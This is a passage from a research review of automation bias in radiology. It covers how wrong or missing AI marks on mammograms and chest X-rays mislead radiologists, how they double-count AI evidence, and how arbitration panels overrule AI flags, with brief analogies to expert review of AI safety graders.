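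Testers who plan to blind their experts should therefore choose the combination rule first. If one flag is enough to fail an output, they should expect blinding to produce more flags, including false ones. If they investigate every disagreement, blinding will give them more to investigate but may leave fewer false alarms at the end.

### Wrong suggestions from an AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong answers they believe came from an AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

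The last column of the table shows estimated overall accuracy on those 40 mammograms, calculated by applying the two measured rates to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
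| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. By this estimate, the two less experienced groups did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the most experienced group did barely better. They overruled some correct suggestions and followed most of the wrong ones. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

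The gap between the two middle columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones, because every case came with a suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the simulated system had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

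### Showing the AI's answer before or after

If seeing the answer first is the problem, the expert could decide before seeing it. The Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment published in *European Radiology* and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first session, with an AI in the second, and with both the AI and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

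The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. That gave 60 altered cases and 360 readings of them per session. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and in the other half, the radiologist decided first and could revise after seeing it.

| | Led astray with the AI alone | Led astray with heatmaps added |
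|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Recommendation shown after the radiologist decided | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Deciding first made almost no difference. The bottom row shows how often radiologists gave up their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The least experienced did this in 38.3% of the altered cases and the most experienced in 28.3%.

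There are too few readings to rule out a modest benefit from deciding first. If the readings are treated as independent, the 2.2-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the true margin is wider because six readers each contributed many readings. The two rows also measure slightly different things, since the top row may include mistakes that the radiologists would have made without the AI, while the bottom row includes only changes from right to wrong.

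Recording an expert's first verdict doesn't stop the expert from changing it, but it lets others see what the expert thought beforehand, and a combination rule can use the original answer. If testers let an expert replace a blind rating after seeing the grader's score, they should keep both ratings and count how often the changes were right. If they keep only the final rating, nobody can tell whether the expert corrected a mistake or just deferred to the grader.

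The heatmaps seem to have halved the problem, but there are two reasons for caution. Every radiologist used them in the last session, after reading the same cases twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also created the errors by altering the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could have contradicted the altered recommendations and revealed the errors. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap may highlight the feature that caused the error.

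Sánchez is sceptical of such explanations for a related reason. They are approximations that software computes after the AI has reached its answer, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A persuasive explanation may raise a doctor's trust without helping them tell when the AI is wrong. Even in Pesapane's experiment, the AI misled radiologists who had the heatmaps in more than one in six altered cases.

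### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Screening AIs usually mark suspicious areas on the image, so when one misses a cancer, the reader sees no mark there. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how readers respond to the missing mark. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

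The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these was 71% unaided (about ten cancers) and 39% with the AI (five or six). With the AI, their eyes also paused slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

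The AI's false alarms did no comparable damage. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Hall takes this to mean that readers' scepticism toward the marks is reasonably well calibrated. That interpretation is generous, because the readers still wanted to recall about six in ten of these healthy women.

Oddly, false alarms may have made readers more accurate because the marks came with scores, and a low score can reassure. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had AI marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. Readers may have taken such scores as a sign that the AI had detected the spot and rated it as not very suspicious.

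The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found this pattern earlier with an AI from the same company. Radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without the AI and then with it. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Both figures moved toward those of the AI alone, which had 69% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

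Almost all the changes were from positive to negative. The first readers switched from positive to negative 66 times and from negative to positive twice, and the second readers did so 102 and four times. Of the 168 switches to negative, 111 were correct because the women were healthy, but 57 involved women with cancer. After the two readers had discussed the flagged cases, the team missed 39 cancers that it had found without the AI and found 16 that it had missed without it.

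These experiments suggest that an AI's failure to mark a cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm. Readers can inspect a spot that the AI has wrongly marked, and further tests can settle the matter if they aren't sure. When the AI misses a cancer, they have no marked spot to inspect, and a woman who isn't recalled gets no further tests. Readers don't always reject false alarms, though, and many of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment accepted suggestions that were too high.

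An AI safety tester faces the same asymmetry when a grader passes a transcript. A reviewer can check a flagged sentence in a minute, but to check a pass, they must read the whole transcript as if the grader had never seen it. Hiding the verdict would make this easier, as long as the reviewer gets a mix of passed and flagged transcripts.

But looking less at the rest of the image isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With an AI's help, the radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent longer on the tumours. Their overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

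Both results can be true, because the overall effect depends on how many cancers the AI misses. Let m be the share of cancers it misses, L the drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and g their gain on the cancers it marks. The change in overall sensitivity is

(1 − m)g − mL,

so the AI helps readers find more cancers only if g is greater than mL/(1 − m). In the English eye-tracking study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and L was 32 points, so readers would have needed to gain more than 17 points on the other 26 cancers to come out ahead. If an AI missed 15% of cancers and the drop stayed the same, a gain of about six points would be enough.

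A developer could reduce m by having the AI mark more areas, but extra marks take time to check. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. The researchers, quoted by AuntMinnie, therefore want vendors to minimise missed cancers without adding marks.

### Telling readers who went first

Readers might be more careful if they knew the first answer came from a machine. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could accept, dismiss or add marks. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random, and a separate random draw decided whether the second reader was told which. The marks looked the same in either case.

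Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew who it was and 13.6% when they didn't. These percentages appear to be shares of all readings, including the many in which the first reader made no mistake. They also seem to combine cases where the first reader was an AI with cases where it was a colleague. The experiment therefore supports telling readers where an answer came from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning that it came from an AI.

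Sossavi and colleagues also compared cases in which the AI and the human first readers were equally right or wrong. The second reader's odds of reaching the correct answer were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. They attribute this to healthy scepticism toward the AI, but its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless lumps.

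Despite this advantage, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. They knew the source in seven of the 13 cases.

The results also support the point about cases where the first reader leaves no mark. Counting each breast separately, second readers dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed (38%). Missed cancers may be harder to see, so the lack of a mark may not explain the whole gap.

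These radiologists behaved quite differently from the ones who followed most of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment. One likely reason is that Sossavi's readers had prepared by practising on sample cases and reading a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, whereas Dratsch's had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But in a trial Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions from a language model still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of training about AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

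### From experiments to ordinary screening

All the experiments with AI used a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening centre would see, and this changes how people read. The mammograms in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues came from ordinary screening, where the original radiologists had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The study's radiologists read the same images in a set that was half cancers, and without the AI they had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. They had not been told the proportion of cancers, but they probably noticed that it was high and began to recall women more readily. An AI set up for ordinary screening then moved their decisions back toward those they would ordinarily make. Part of what looks like automation bias in such a study may be the AI correcting the readers' response to an unusual set of cases.

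The inflated error rates could distort the results in either direction. They make harmful advice more common than it would be in a clinic, so the overall damage looks larger. But readers who see many mistakes may also grow suspicious of the advice, which would make the effect of each mistake look smaller.

In ordinary screening, readers have few chances to learn that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead them. An English reader has to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, of which about 43 would show a cancer that screening detects. If an AI missed 15% of those cancers, the reader would see only six or seven of its misses in a year. If the reader missed one of these cancers too, they might not find out until the woman developed symptoms.

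The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Sánchez reports that AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The benefit of AI support outweighed any automation bias in that programme. The trial did not measure how many more cancers the readers would have found if they had searched the unmarked parts of each image as carefully as they did before they had AI support.

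## Radiologists given an AI's probabilities

Some medical AIs give a probability, such as a 30% chance of pneumonia, and leave the radiologist to combine it with their own reading. A radiologist who knew exactly how much weight to give that number would never do worse for seeing it, because they could always ignore it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what professional radiologists do with such probabilities and found that seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

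### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each of several findings from the image alone. The radiologists always saw the image. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up.

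Every way of running this comparison has a weakness, so the researchers used three:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. This shows how the AI changes one person's view of one case, but they might remember the case.
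- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Here the AI can't influence the unaided reading, but a second look might help by itself.

The three versions gave similar results.

The radiologists were well prepared. They read a summary of the AI's accuracy, looked at its output on 50 example X-rays and had to pass a quiz. Afterwards, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

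Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. About 15% of the cases were positive by the panel's standard.

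### What the AI and the clinical history added

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When a case with the finding and a case without it were picked at random, the AI gave the case with the finding a higher probability 85% of the time. A simple formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate raised this to 88%, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

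Without the clinical history or the AI's probabilities, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 22.6 points away from the panel's verdict, which counts as 0 or 100. Seeing the clinical history reduced this gap by 0.9 points, or 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities increased it by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so any average benefit was probably half a point at most. The AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to its own, so they hadn't ignored it. They also took slightly longer with it.

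*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports a small improvement in the same radiologists' answers on 15 findings. Their agreement with the panel rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, which removes about one error in 20. Agreement is so high partly because most of these findings are rare.

Clinical history can help because it contains contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the AI never received. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes an infection more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely, but the image doesn't show whether the patient has been coughing. Contextual information is the most straightforward way for expert review to add signal. A chemist reviewing a model's answer has it if they know from the laboratory that a step fails and the grader's rubric doesn't mention this.

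The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

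Some of this harm could come from how the researchers measured accuracy. Suppose 25% of a group of similar cases have the finding. A radiologist who answers 10% for all of them is 30 points off on average, while one who correctly answers 25% is 37.5 points off. The measure favors extreme answers. But radiologists also made more wrong treatment decisions when they saw an uncertain AI prediction, which this flaw can't explain.

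### How to weigh two pieces of evidence

The researchers' explanation uses odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. The factor is how many times more often that evidence turns up when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence can have its own weight:

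log(final odds) = d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading) + b × log(the AI's factor).

A radiologist gives weight d to their own reading and weight b to the AI's evidence. A perfect reasoner sets both to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. A radiologist whose b is smaller than d under-weights the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, the radiologist has automation bias.

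A radiologist who under-weights the AI wastes information but does no worse than without it, provided they give their own reading its full weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 31%, and the AI then supplies new evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. The correct answer is 64%, but if b is 0.26, the radiologist moves only to 39%. For any b between 0 and 1, the result lies between the radiologist's own answer and the correct one. The radiologist will therefore miss some changes they should have made, but any decision they do change will match the one a perfect reasoner would have made.

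Radiologists can do harm by giving the AI's probability too much weight, because they may then overshoot the correct answer. They can also do harm by ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, even if they give the AI no more than its normal weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI's output is also four times as common in patients with the disease.

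If the AI responded to something else in the image, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If it responded to the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability stays at 31%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will say 64% in both cases.

The radiologists in the experiment acted as though missing a finding was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which means following up once the probability passes about one in three. The patient therefore goes home at 31% but has more tests at 64%. Nobody has made a factual mistake, since the shadow is there and the AI is right that it is suspicious, but the radiologist would have made the better decision without the AI.

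The table compares the correct answer with the answers of two radiologists who ignore the overlap. One gives the AI's evidence full weight, and the other gives it a weight of 0.26. "Half new" means half of the AI's evidence, on the logarithmic scale, is new to the radiologist.

| The AI's evidence | Correct probability | Full weight on the AI | Weight of 0.26 on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new | 64% | 64% | 39% |
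| Half new | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| Nothing new | 31% | 64% | 39% |

The cautious radiologist in the last column is much closer to the truth in the bottom row, though still just above the threshold for more tests. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that too little trust in an AI can offset double-counting. Persuading people to trust an accurate AI more can therefore make their decisions worse if they still ignore the overlap.

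Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose only 15% of patients have a finding, and the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays that look to the radiologist like this one. An AI probability of 40% is then surprisingly low and should make the radiologist less worried. A radiologist who compares it only with the 15% would see it as evidence for the finding.

An expert who reviews a flagged transcript can easily make the same mistake. If the grader flagged an answer for naming a dangerous reagent, and the expert is already worried about that reagent, the flag shouldn't make the expert any more worried. An expert who sees only the grader's score can't tell whether the flag and the worry have the same source. Showing the passage that triggered the flag would help, although it would also direct the expert's attention to that passage.

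### Whether radiologists really do this

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to the readings of radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted best by a wide margin. Its weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologists' own. Overall, these radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas those in Dratsch's breast-screening experiment followed most of their AI's wrong suggestions.

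They also sorted the readings by how strong the AI's evidence looked on its own and how much it added to the radiologist's unaided answer. Negative numbers in the table mean the gap from the panel's verdict shrank.

| The AI's evidence, taken on its own | Share of readings | Observed change in gap (points) | Estimated change for a perfect reasoner (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and doesn't look too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
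| Points the right way but looks too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The AI helped in the one group where ignoring the overlap can't do harm, and did harm in the other two. Weighted by each group's share, the three observed changes almost exactly cancel. A perfect reasoner would have reduced the average gap by nearly eight points, or about a third. Some of that improvement would come from correcting probabilities that the radiologists tend to state too high or too low, rather than from the AI's information.

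The evidence for double-counting is firmer than the evidence that radiologists undervalue the AI. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the finding was present, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. But the version that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

However, people may not add up weighted evidence at all. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI said which answer was more likely. A weighted-odds model captured 42% of the predictable variation in their average answers, while rival models captured over 90%. The weighted-odds model failed mainly on people who were nearly certain. It predicts that they will move only slightly away from near-certainty,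 but they moved a lot when the AI disagreed with them and hardly at all when it agreed.

Kovach and colleagues found hints of the same pattern in the radiologists' data when the AI's prediction was confident. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are therefore best read as a summary of the radiologists' answers, not a description of how they think.

Half of the people in the face experiment learned how accurate the AI was, and this hardly changed how they used it. To allow for overlap, people would also need to know how the AI behaves on images that look to them like the one they are judging, and accuracy figures don't show this. A tester who gives experts a grader's sensitivity and specificity still hasn't given them this information.

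### Sending each case to one or the other

If radiologists use the AI this badly, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between them. To find the best way to delegate cases, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI at each level of the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and the AI cost nothing. The comparison uses the error rates measured in the experiment, so it doesn't depend on the updating model.

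Showing a radiologist the AI's probability is seldom the best choice. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its probability helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its probability.

For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. Even the policy that minimizes losses from wrong decisions saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every case. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would instead decide 21% of cases, and a radiologist who had seen its probability would decide the rest.

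Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for a clear division of work between AI systems and radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America announced their editorial (RSNA, 2025).

The policy treats one finding at a time, which makes it look better than it is. If a radiologist has to open an X-ray to check the heart, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that only the difficult cases reached them. The policy also assumes that the AI makes confident mistakes at the rate found in 324 patients. That may be acceptable for common findings, but when a harm is rare and severe, a sample of that size is too small for a safety tester to decide that a grader's confident passes need no review.

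A hospital could also have the radiologist read every case without seeing the AI's probability, then use a formula to combine the two probabilities. The formula described earlier was slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but it needs a radiologist for every case. Agarwal and colleagues left this option out of the policy because radiologists might change their answers if they knew that a formula would adjust them.

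### What would change the policy

Radiologists might learn to use the AI better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started deferring to it. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and patients' death rates did not change.

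Choosing or training people to judge their own accuracy well might help too. Martin found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. The gain was about half a percentage point larger for each standard deviation of better calibration, but this difference was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses.

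Changes to the AI could matter more. An AI that also read the clinical history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage, and more cases would go to the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that if people keep ignoring the overlap while an AI improves, the AI eventually does better alone than with their help. In the paper's model, when the overlap is large enough, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. Kong and colleagues suggest training an AI to supply what its users lack, which could make the pair more accurate even if the AI got no better.

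An AI that is much more accurate than its users can help them a lot even when they use it badly. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than the people using it. The radiologists had far less to gain, because many of them were nearly as good as CheXpert, or better than it.

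### A reference standard made of opinions

The panel's verdict is itself expert opinion, and the five specialists were often unsure. In about 30% of the main cases, their average probability was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but the standard still contains a yes or a no for each of those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that nothing better exists for most of these findings. Many have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. A standard based on test results would leave out most patients who seemed healthy. They argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration often relies on such panels when it evaluates medical AI.

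They also repeated the analysis with other standards, including the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment, and report that their results hold. These standards agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases. This offers limited reassurance, because a standard with no positive findings would have agreed in about 85%.

The results in their appendix strongly support the finding that showing radiologists the AI's probabilities brings no large average benefit. Depending on the standard, the AI's effect on the average gap ranged from a reduction of 0.6 points to an increase of 1.9. The AI's lead over the radiologists is much less certain. It beat 78% of them when specialists set the standard, but only 43% or 48% when other participants did. The participants' standards may favour the radiologists, who probably share some habits and mistakes.

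The benefit of clinical history also depends on who sets the standard. It was largest, at 1.4 points, when the standard came from participants who had seen the history, and it disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the specialists having read the same notes as the radiologists. But the X-ray-only standard isn't a fair test of clinical history either, because a radiologist can be marked wrong for using a relevant fact that the people who set the standard never saw. Safety testers face the same problem when a reviewer knows something that the experts who labelled the transcripts didn't.

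## Arbitration when the human and the AI reader disagree

In English breast screening, arbitration between two human readers prevents many recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, examined a year of records for 805,206 women. At least one reader wanted to recall 6.19% of them, but arbitration cut this to 4.08%, sparing about 17,000 women further tests. The first readers alone wanted to recall 4.76%. Double reading with arbitration also found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.80% for the first reader alone, according to AuntMinnie's *does double reading improve breast cancer screening*.

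Neither percentage includes cancers that the arbitrators dismissed, because screening finds a cancer only if the centre recalls the woman. To count those missed cancers, researchers have to wait and see which women are later diagnosed.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports outcomes for women screened in Norway, where a panel discusses every mammogram that either of two radiologists marks as possibly abnormal. The panels recalled 19,780 women, 15% of whom had cancer, and dismissed 30,242. By the end of the next screening round, two years later, at least 394 of the dismissed women (1.3%) had been diagnosed with cancer. The panels therefore sorted the women well, but the dismissed women's odds of being diagnosed with cancer between screenings were still 2.4 times those of women whom both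 radiologists had passed.

Some of those later cancers may have been far from the spot the panel discussed. Two smaller studies checked this. Radiology Business describes an Irish study in which 12 of 1,285 returning women had cancer at the original site of concern. In an English audit, *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) found a later cancer on the same side in 11 of 829 women whom arbitrators had sent back to routine screening. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues reviewed the research on arbitration and found too little follow-up of later cancers and little guidance for centres on how to arbitrate.

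### An AI in place of the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration between a human and an AI with the follow-up that most studies lack. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. Google's AI could not process about 9% of the cases, which left 45,602 women. The human arm used the two original readers' verdicts. In the AI arm, the AI's verdict replaced the second reader's. Twenty-two readers from the same centres then worked in pairs to arbitrate both arms afresh. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

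The reference standard was any breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. That included 352 cancers found at the original screening, 136 interval cancers (diagnosed before the next screening), and 235 found at the next screening. Many of the later cancers would have been hard or impossible to see on the first mammogram, so a sensitivity near 50% is normal by this standard. In the table, "before" counts a case as recalled if either reader recalled it.

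| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

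Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the human arm. Afterwards it had 356, only 9 more than the human arm. Arbitration also removed the AI arm's extra false alarms, so the two arms ended up practically equal.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, where panels already reviewed every recall. Warren and colleagues report a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their totals imply a saving closer to a third.

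A companion study of the same AI shows how misleading detection figures can be without arbitration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the records of 115,973 women from five screening services. The AI alone detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first readers, but its specificity was slightly lower. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the AI as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7%, but they could follow cases only as far as arbitration. In the London arbitration study, the AI arm had a similar lead of 17% before arbitration, which fell to under 3% afterwards.

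Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI silently at two services in late 2023 and early 2024, with a threshold based on images from about eight years earlier. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. In live use, the excess flags before then would have gone to the arbitrators. AI testers face the same risk if they keep a grader's threshold when they start testing a new model whose answers look different.

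### The 93 overruled cancers

The London panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. Specialists had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The tumour and nothing else | 24 |
| The tumour and other places | 20 |
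| One tumour but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

One can read this as a failure of arbitration. In 48 of the 84 women, the AI had marked a real tumour, usually long before doctors diagnosed it. Delay matters because tumours grow. In Norway, invasive interval cancers in women whom a panel had dismissed had a median diameter of 20 mm, compared with 13 mm for those found by screening.

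The opposite view is that the panels rightly rejected flags that were correct by luck. The AI flagged 7% of healthy women. If it had flagged women at random at that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 whose cancers surfaced later. It flagged about 105, so luck could account for roughly a quarter of them. But it marked the right place in only about 57 of the 105. A mark in the wrong place may do little good for a woman with cancer, because the clinic may examine that spot, find nothing and send her home reassured.

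The panels also overruled 2,307 flags on women who stayed healthy, so about 96% of their decisions to overrule the AI were correct. If the panels had accepted all 2,400 overruled flags, they would have recalled about 26 women for each one with cancer, and about 50 for each tumour known to be correctly marked. By comparison, one in five of the women the AI arm did recall had cancer. Always accepting the AI's flags would therefore have been a poor substitute for the panels.

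Yet being right 96% of the time shows little skill when nearly all the flags are false. A better test is whether the panels overruled a smaller share of the correct flags than of the false ones. They overruled 74% of the arbitrated flags on healthy women and 76% (80 of about 105) of those on women whose cancers surfaced later. The panels were right to reject most of the AI's flags, but they apparently could not tell which flags were correct.

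Women whose flags the arbitrators rejected were still more likely to have a cancer that surfaced later. Of these 2,400 women, 3.3% did, compared with about 0.6% of women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged. Some of this difference may come from the AI picking up signs of general risk rather than a tumour that anyone could have biopsied in 2016.

### Why the panels overruled correct flags

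The arbitrators saw the AI's boxes on the mammogram, without scores or an explanation. In the overruled cancer cases, the AI had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in wrong places, compared with 0.52 in all cancer cases. Arbitrators who find one box obviously wrong may give less attention to the next.

For some women, the panels also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. These were available for about three-quarters of the women with overruled cancers, but for only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is reassuring, so comparing images gave the panels a sensible reason to overrule the AI, but it may have misled them about some slow-growing tumours. Distrust may also have contributed. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

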